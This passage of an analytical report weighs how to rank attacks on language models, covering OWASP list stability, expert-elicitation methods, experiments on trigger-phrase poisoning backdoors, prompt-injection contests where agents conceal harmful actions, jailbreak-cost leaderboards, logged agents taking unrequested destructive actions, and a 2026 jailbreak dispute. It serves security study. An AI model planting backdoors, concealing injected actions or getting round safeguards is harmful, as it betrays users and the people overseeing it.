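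Part of the dispute is whether the list should rank risk before or after defences. A firm might face 100 injection attempts a year, with each success costing it $50,000. If 40% of attempts would succeed without defences and 1% succeed with them, the expected annual loss falls from $2 million to $50,000. The loss without defences is the right figure for deciding whether to keep paying for them, while the loss that remains matters more for deciding what to fix next.

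The choice of databases may also have produced some of the gap. A collection of harms caused by AI will contain many cases of false output, because invented facts are easy to notice. A victim of injection may notice only that data has leaked, so if the classifiers put each record under a single entry, they would have counted many injections as disclosures.

Researchers could test OWASP's explanation by comparing firms with strong and weak defences against injection. If defences are keeping the count low, the weakly defended firms should suffer many more successful attacks. Logs of blocked attempts would also help, although firms seldom publish them.

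The vote and the data differed less on excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the entry on which expert judgment and the record match most clearly, though his company sells security for AI agents. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize is sceptical of its rise to third. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting it could make it less secure. He is mainly objecting to the remedy, and his argument doesn't establish how much damage agents with too much power have done.

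### How stable is the order?

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares two orders of the same items. With d for the difference between an item's two ranks and n for the number of items,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. Each of the ten entries in the 2025 edition has a counterpart in the 2026 edition if hidden context exposure counts as the successor to system prompt leakage. The squared differences in rank add up to 58, so ρ = 1 − 348/990 = 0.65. Dropping that pair and renumbering the other nine entries gives a ρ of 0.68.

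The 2023 and 2025 editions are harder to compare, because OWASP dropped two entries, added two and redefined several others. The correlation depends on which entries count as the same:

| Entries compared, 2023 and 2025 | Number | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All with a plausible successor | 8 | 0.43 |
| The same, without unbounded consumption and misinformation | 6 | 0.43 |
| Also without poisoning | 5 | 0.60 |
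| Also without output handling, leaving only entries that kept their names | 4 | 0.80 |
| Every entry in either edition, with absent ones tied for last | 12 | 0.56 |

Strict matching makes the list look more stable, partly because it excludes entries that OWASP renamed, including some of those that moved furthest. It also leaves very few entries, and with only four, a single swap between neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.80. Treating absent entries as tied for last uses all the data but is wrong for model theft, which OWASP moved into another entry rather than judging it unimportant.

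Between the 2023 and 2026 lists, ρ is only 0.07 for the eight entries with a successor. Injection ranked first both times, and without it ρ for the other seven is −0.39. Much of that negative correlation comes from output handling, which fell from second to tenth, but excluding both entries still leaves ρ at −0.03. Apart from first place, the 2023 order was almost no help in predicting the 2026 order.

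Changes in rank between editions don't show that the voters were unreliable. The risks have changed too, because most applications were simple chat programs when the list began and many are now agents that can change files and send messages. A risk can also grow but fall in rank if other risks grow faster. OWASP added to the output handling entry in the same edition that moved it to last place. To measure the reliability of the vote, OWASP could ask two separate panels to rank the same definitions in the same month. Successive editions can't be used for this because the voters in each one already know the previous order.

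In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which the model acts on its own. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other. A team that runs an email agent needs both, but the ranks don't show whether the third-ranked risk on one list is more severe than the third-ranked risk on the other.

### What practitioners have feared since 2020

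In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, followed by model stealing. The subject was still new to industry, and 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

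Nobody in 2020 could have chosen prompt injection, which was not named until 2022. Machine learning then mostly meant models that sorted or predicted things, such as programs that flag fraudulent payments. These models had no instructions for an attacker to override, so poisoning their training data was an obvious way to control them. Many companies now rent a model that another company trained, and may see poisoning as their supplier's responsibility.

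Publicity may also have affected the 2020 ranking, as Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning caught companies' attention because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. The sample was also small. If nine of 28 organisations choose an attack, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 18% to 51%, so another attack could easily be the true leader. Each organisation also judged the danger to itself, while OWASP's voters judge the danger to applications in general. The different orders in 2020 and 2026 are therefore no evidence that poisoning has become less severe.

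Later surveys were larger and covered different questions. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had encountered and which concerned them. Respondents' knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they saw the threats, so a survey's ranking depends partly on who takes part.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared how they used AI with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks. Each set of assumptions fitted some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that companies rarely expose. Ranking attacks by their results in research papers may therefore overrate those that need such information.

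A 2025 Gartner survey gives some support to OWASP's view that public databases miss many injections. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. But many of these attacks may have failed, and the share of firms attacked shows how common attacks are without measuring the damage.

### Asking experts for numbers

Structured elicitation replaces "which attack is worst?" with questions whose answers can be checked, such as "Of 1,000 companies whose AI assistant reads outside email, how many will lose data to prompt injection in the next year?" Experts can still disagree about the answer, but not because they define "severe" differently.

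In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for unusual ones, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity stops a senior person from dominating, but the experts can still see what the majority thinks.

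The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then compare anonymous answers, exchange evidence and resolve any differences in how they interpret the question. They do not have to reach a consensus. Each gives a second estimate privately, and the coordinator combines these estimates.

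The ranges need converting before anyone can compare them, because a range that someone is 60% sure of should be narrower than one they are 90% sure of. With L and U for the lowest and highest values, B for the best guess and C for the stated confidence, the limits for a standard confidence S are

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S / C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S / C

An expert might answer the email question with a best guess of 50 companies and a range of 20 to 140, at 60% confidence. Converted to 80% confidence, the range becomes 10 to 170. The conversion assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate, which it often isn't.

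Roger Cooke's "classical model" checks this assumption. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers the coordinator knows but the experts do not. For each question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time if the expert is well calibrated.

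Let s be the actual share of true answers in each interval, p the expected share and N the number of calibration questions. The method calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

and compares T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a T at least this large by chance. Here are two imaginary experts who each answered 20 calibration questions:

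| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the 5% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| T | 0 | 0.22 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.97 | 0.006 |

Expert B was overconfident, since the truth fell outside B's 90% range eight times instead of about twice. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get about 99% of the weight. The method can also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

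In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 past studies. They calculated the weights from some of the calibration questions and used the rest to check the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines statistical accuracy with informativeness. Equal weighting did better on statistical accuracy alone, so the advantage of performance weighting came from its much narrower ranges.

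Good calibration questions about attacks on language models would be hard to find. A coordinator could ask what share of distinct entries succeeded in the public attack contests that Damianakis and Psounis studied. But a specialist may already know that result, and skill at guessing contest results may not carry over to estimating losses. There are also hardly any past cases of a poisoned model causing a disaster that a coordinator could ask about.

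### Expert panels on AI-enabled attacks

The recent elicitations mostly concern attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. They are especially relevant to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak's potential harm depends on what the jailbroken model would let someone do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place. The safeguards included protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so the drop of 1.1 percentage points does not measure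 the severity of jailbreaks alone.

Most of the experts in this study expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but a model had reached it by April 2025. The error shows that a large panel's median can be badly wrong about AI. It doesn't refute the experts' estimates of pandemic risk, which depend on different knowledge, but nobody can check those estimates in the same way.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used expert elicitation to assess the risk of cyberattacks that use AI. In a pilot for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues showed experts how AI had performed on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them to estimate probabilities for a real attack. Later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the approach to nine kinds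 of attack. It splits each into the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' estimates and multiplies the values, which produces a range of possible losses. The range is wider when the experts are less certain.

The later study used a Delphi panel of human experts and also had language models play experts. Simulated experts are cheap enough to run on many scenarios, but copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

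### Agreement from evidence and agreement from imitation

Estimates usually move closer together between rounds, but this alone doesn't show that they have improved. For example, five experts might put the chance of a successful attack at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. If they see the median of 5% and each moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The range has halved from 39 percentage points to 19.5, although nobody has learned anything about the attack.

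In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students estimated facts such as Switzerland's population density. When students could see one another's answers, the answers converged and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. But in 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that groups became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, probably because people with better answers changed them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was right.

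A study can test whether experts' estimates converge because of evidence or imitation by randomly dividing the experts into three groups after the first round. One group sees only the other experts' numbers, another sees only their evidence and arguments, and the third sees nothing new. All three then estimate again. If estimates converge as much in the first group as in the second, imitation is enough to explain the convergence. IDEA does not make this comparison, but its experts give their second estimates privately, which removes the pressure to agree in public.

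OWASP's voters may also influence one another, even if they vote separately. They have read the earlier editions, and many work for companies that have organised their products and training around them. Some of the support for injection could come from its already being ranked first. OWASP could test this by showing some voters the entries in random order, without their previous ranks, although most would probably remember which came first.

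### Where the disagreement goes

The procedures differ in how much disagreement they let readers see:

| Procedure | Typical published result | Disagreement that readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 | One order | In 2026, the main gaps between vote and incidents, but not the split among voters |
| Survey with one choice each | The share of people who chose each attack | The split over first place, but not over the rest |
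| Delphi | The median and spread in each round | How far apart the experts were and how far they moved |
| IDEA | Anonymous individual ranges and their average | Which experts differed, and whether their ranges overlap |
| Cooke's method | A weighted estimate, with each expert's scores | The same, along with how well each expert did on known answers |

An average ranking can hide serious disagreement among experts. Suppose ten experts rank five attack classes. Poisoning gets an average rank of 3 if all ten put it third, but also if five put it first and five put it last, and it could appear in the middle of the published list in both cases. In the second case, the experts who put it first may work for companies that train their own models, while the others work for companies that rent them. These two kinds of company need separate lists because the average rank is wrong for both.

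## Attack experiments and incident records

Researchers can run attacks and count what happens, which adds measurements to the opinions of voters and panels. Since 2025, several teams have done this on a large scale for poisoning, injection and jailbreaks. Their results are good evidence of whether an attack works and which models resist it best. It is less clear whether they can rank the classes against each other, or whether records of real incidents can fill that gap.

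### Poisoning, measured in documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of a model's training data. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

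The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

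Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

These results are strong evidence that poisoning takes less material than people had thought, which affects its likelihood more than its severity. The experiments start with the poisoned documents already in the training set, so they don't test whether an attacker could get them past the developer's filters, which is an important part of the likelihood. The leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold at that size.

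### Injection, measured in attempts

The largest recent study of indirect injection, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), draws on a three-week public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make an agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack.

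Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between these two models depends on what the researchers count:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Success rate when researchers reran 2,679 winning attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

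Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the first measure but about three times as vulnerable by the second. The overall success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Dividing the successes by the 67,634 submitted attacks would have given an overall rate of 12.8%. Concealment also made a large difference. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply revealed the attack in nearly half of those cases.

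Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how often a single-message attack on an agent succeeds. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while most real attackers would have to guess. But participants could not adapt an attack over several turns, as a real attacker might. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

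In an earlier competition, in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. That success rate, 3.4%, is close to the later figure, but the models, targets and rules were different, so the similarity is weak evidence about progress. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a challenge in November 2026 in which 24 models had break rates from 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) to 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL).

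Agents do far worse in other tests. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed most of them. The company behind the test, Alice, sells AI security, but the result need not conflict with the competition's low rates, because attack success rates are usually much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt, as the table shows for both models.

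### Jailbreaks, measured in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. The paper calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The group tested 1,000 candidates that a program had assembled at random from known components and 500 that experts had helped to assemble.

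| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a lower limit because a failed search does not prove that no jailbreak exists. If 0.3% of the random candidates worked on a model, 1,000 tries would still find none about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also warns that the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its tools, and are not market prices.

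Expert guidance raised the share of candidates that worked from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's answers. The two models that withstood the tested attacks might not withstand these methods. One of the two, Claude Fable 5, had been at the centre of a dispute over a reported jailbreak the month before. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a 100% success rate across the leading models his team had tested, although better safeguards had made the work much harder.

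For newer models, Gray Swan reports the chance that one attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026 the figures were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures cannot show whether the GPT models have become more vulnerable since FAR.AI's test, because a model can occasionally give in to an attack without having a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works every time.

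### Different goals and different units

The other two classes are measured differently. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer of parameters from two older OpenAI models for less than $20 each. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong membership inference attacks on language models, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a record from the training data than to one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

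| Class | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents |
| Indirect injection | A harmful action, usually concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Jailbreak | Help with most dangerous requests in one area | $58, $278 or more than $14,000 |
| Model extraction | One layer of parameters | Less than $20 |
| Membership inference | Telling training records from other records | AUC below 0.7 |

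Nobody can rank the entries in this column by severity. Comparing 250 documents with $58 would require knowing the cost of getting a document into a training set, which Souly and colleagues did not measure. Even a shared unit doesn't help if the attacks have different goals. Extraction cost less than any of the jailbreaks, but it obtained a layer of parameters, while a jailbreak can obtain help with a weapon.

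Results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In another Gray Swan test, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The same model's rate in the competition was 0.5%, about a ninth of the single-attempt rate.

The attempts in this test were not independent. If they had been, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% after 100, far above the measured 63%.

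The form of the attack matters as well as the number of attempts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models for the network company Cisco, and the models ranked differently when attacked with single messages than in longer conversations. Results can differ even more between a general test and a targeted one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. But in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, wunderwuzzi (2026) aimed an attack at the same model and mode and succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

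The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends that testers adapt their attacks to each system and report results for each task as well as overall. Developers' reporting practices still differ widely. In a comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, some of them measured after repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

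Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. Dziemian and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed largely stable during their competition. Timm and colleagues found that calculating cost in other ways changed the prices but not the ranking. A company choosing between two models can therefore learn a lot from these tests if it looks at the right class of attack. Grok 4 was among the more resistant models in the injection competition, but its successor Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test.

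### What the incident records contain

Incident records seem to avoid these problems because they involve real attackers with their own goals, but the people who compile the records rarely sort them by attack class.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports, organises its entries around harm to people. Many entries involve deepfakes or a system's own mistakes, neither of which requires an attack on a model. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is more relevant because its case studies describe attacks step by step. These include researchers' exercises as well as real incidents, so the number of cases can't be used as the number of victims.

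Developers' threat reports contain the best evidence of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers had to get round the model's safeguards, so this was a jailbreak with real victims. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which people used models to plan shootings and bombings. These are harder to classify, because someone planning an attack can sometimes get help without a jailbreak by asking questions that look harmless.

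Developers also see extraction attempts that outsiders cannot. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Such a campaign copies a model's behaviour rather than its parameters, so it counts as model extraction only under a broad definition.

Incident records are most ambiguous for poisoning. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. The chatbots may have learned the claims in training or found them through a web search, and under some definitions only the first would be data poisoning. Public records of membership inference seem to be even rarer, perhaps because people would have no way to find out that an attacker had tested their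 records.

National cyber agencies mostly publish warnings. In May 2025, US and allied agencies named poisoned data as a major risk in joint guidance. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. Both warnings are based on how the technology works rather than on counts of victims. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws records real attacks, but only on flaws with CVE numbers, which leaves out most jailbreaks and poisoned datasets.

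| Class | Where real cases are most likely to appear | Why cases go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | CVE records and researchers' reports | The victim may see only a leak or an odd mistake |
| Jailbreak | Developers' threat reports | Only the developer and the attacker see the conversation |
| Data poisoning | Reports on tampered datasets and model files | The behaviour may stay hidden until a trigger appears |
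| Model extraction | Developers' reports on abusive accounts | The queries can look like ordinary heavy use |
| Membership inference | Almost nowhere | The victim has nothing to notice |

### Correcting for missing cases

An incident enters a public record only if someone notices it and someone publishes it. The expected count is

recorded cases = N × d × r

where N is the number of real cases, d is the chance that someone detects a case and r is the chance that a detected case becomes public. Suppose that in one year 1,000 injections and 200 poisonings do serious damage. If victims detect 10% of the injections and 1% of the poisonings, and half of the detected cases become public, the record will show 50 injections and one poisoning. Injection was five times as common but looks 50 times as common.

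An empty record is even harder to interpret. If each poisoning had a 1% chance of reaching the public record, about 300 could occur in a year and there would still be a 5% chance that none were recorded.

Poisoning is likely to be especially hard to detect because, as Souly and colleagues point out, ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. Injection is also hard to detect, though less so. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply concealed it, so an ordinary user would have had no reason to complain about thousands of the winning attacks.

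Attacks also differ in how likely they are to be published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Researchers who fear trouble may withhold a serious jailbreak and publish a mild one. Security companies, by contrast, have an incentive to publish dramatic injections because these help advertise products that block them.

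A company could estimate its detection rate by staging attacks. If its testers sent staff 50 harmless injections and the staff reported five, the detection rate would be about 10%, and three reports of real attacks in the same period would suggest about 30 real attacks. The estimate would be rough, because real attackers may hide their attacks better than the testers do. For poisoning, one team could train a model with a known backdoor and ask another team to find it.

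Developers can also use logs to assess how harmful an agent's actions are. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. When users approved each action by hand, 6.3% of flagged sessions included an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. When an automated check reviewed the actions, the share was 2.4%. These figures do not separate attacks from the agent's own mistakes, but a developer could grade confirmed injections in the same way.

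### Attacker cost for a fixed harm

One possible common unit is the cost to an attacker of causing a particular harm, such as stealing 1,000 private emails from a company. If attempts are independent, the expected cost is

expected cost = F + c / p

where F is the cost of preparation, c is the cost of each attempt and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The numbers that follow are invented. An injection might take $500 to prepare and $1 per attempt, with a 0.5% chance of success, for an expected cost of $700. A poisoning campaign might cost $2,500 with a 1% chance of reaching the company's assistant and leaking the mail, for an expected cost of $250,000.

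The cost comparison has to account for the number of victims, because one backdoor can affect everyone who uses the poisoned model. Injection looks far cheaper, but if a successful poisoning campaign leaked mail from 1,000 companies, it would cost $250 per company, and poisoning would be the cheaper attack.

To fill in these numbers, researchers would need success rates against systems with their real defences switched on, the price of an attacker's time and computing, and the chance that the attacker gets caught or loses an account. For poisoning, they would also need the share of planted documents that survives a developer's filters. FAR.AI's prices cover only part of this, because finding a jailbreak is just one step towards harm.

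A fair comparison of jailbreaks and injections also has to account for who chooses the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try every model on the market, so a jailbreak comparison should use the model that is easiest to jailbreak among those that can give useful help. An attacker who wants a particular company's email, however, has to attack whichever assistant that company uses, so an injection comparison should weight each model by how many people rely on it.

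gentic.news describes ACE, a benchmark that measures the cost of breaking an agent in dollars. It explains that a cost of $10.21 might deter someone who hopes to steal $5 worth of data, while a cost of $0.52 would deter almost nobody. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, instead gives each model one risk score from 0 to 1,000. In August 2026, GPT 5.6 Terra scored 83 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 316. The shared scale makes models easy to compare, but a score doesn't correspond to an amount of money or harm, and the scores rank models rather than attack classes.

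As with attack trees, cost alone is not enough to rank the classes by severity, because someone still has to judge how bad one harm is compared with another.

### Expected loss

The second candidate is expected loss, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the average loss per success. Most of the data on attempts are in private logs. Experiments can estimate the chance of success if the test resembles the real system. Loss figures could come from insurance claims, repair bills and court cases, but victims would have to record which class of attack caused each loss. No one appears to have published estimates of expected loss for all the main classes on the same basis.

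Calculating expected loss also requires putting a value on harms that have no market price, including deaths and the exposure of medical records. Two analysts with the same data could rank jailbreaks and injection in opposite orders because one gives more weight to a small chance of mass casualties.

Losses from rare disasters are the hardest to estimate, and they can dominate the total. Suppose injections cost an industry $5 million a year in 100 incidents of $50,000 each, while a poisoned model causes a $10 billion disaster once in 1,000 years on average. Poisoning has the higher expected loss, at $10 million a year. But there is about a 98% chance that no such disaster would occur in 20 years, and an analyst relying on perfect records from that period would then put the loss from poisoning at zero. A better figure would require a model of how the disaster could happen, with expert estimates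 for the steps that nobody has observed.

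## The 2026 dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, and the severity scales that followed

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had about a day to decide how severe the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak was. They had no agreed scale and reached opposite conclusions. Users worldwide lost access to one of the most capable public models for more than two weeks. The dispute prompted new proposals for rating jailbreaks.

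### What happened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

| Date | Event |
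|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the day of the order, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it, without explaining the threat. The letter imposing the controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

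According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly, so it suspended access for everyone.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks also complained that Anthropic had defended itself by "saying the jailbreak isn't serious", which he thought inconsistent for a company that stresses safety (IBTimes UK, *Why Claude Fable 5 Was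 Banned Worldwide*).

Anthropic's statement of 12 June called the jailbreak narrow, ITPro reported in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The company said later testing supported that view. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, meaning that it reached only low-risk tasks that the safeguards block as a precaution.

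Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model did ordinary defensive work and that nobody had bypassed its safeguards. The report therefore received three different ratings: a threat to national security, a minor jailbreak and no jailbreak.

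### Did they rate the same thing?

The two sides seem to have judged partly different things. Anthropic rated the output in Amazon's report, while officials were also concerned about the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that other models posed no such threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

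The government's legal grounds also went beyond the severity of the jailbreak. Mayer Brown explains that one ground was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That ground concerns who might obtain a model, which affects the likelihood of harm. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, although their evidence was unclear and Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If the suspicion was correct, the risk was higher than Anthropic thought, even if Anthropic was right about the severity.

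The public evidence supports Anthropic's rating of the output, but it shows less about what else the jailbreak could have unlocked. According to Luta Security, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Success on such code doesn't show whether the jailbreak would have helped someone find a serious, previously unknown flaw. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post reports only whether weaker models could produce the same results, not how often they succeeded or how much help they needed.

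Almost all of this evidence also comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. The government has not published a competing analysis. Kessler said that assessing such models is the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but they were judging the safeguards as a whole, not this jailbreak.

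The dispute ended without settling who was right. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials could conclude that their pressure had fixed a real problem, while Anthropic could reply that the problem was minor and the fix had a drawback, because the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

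### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

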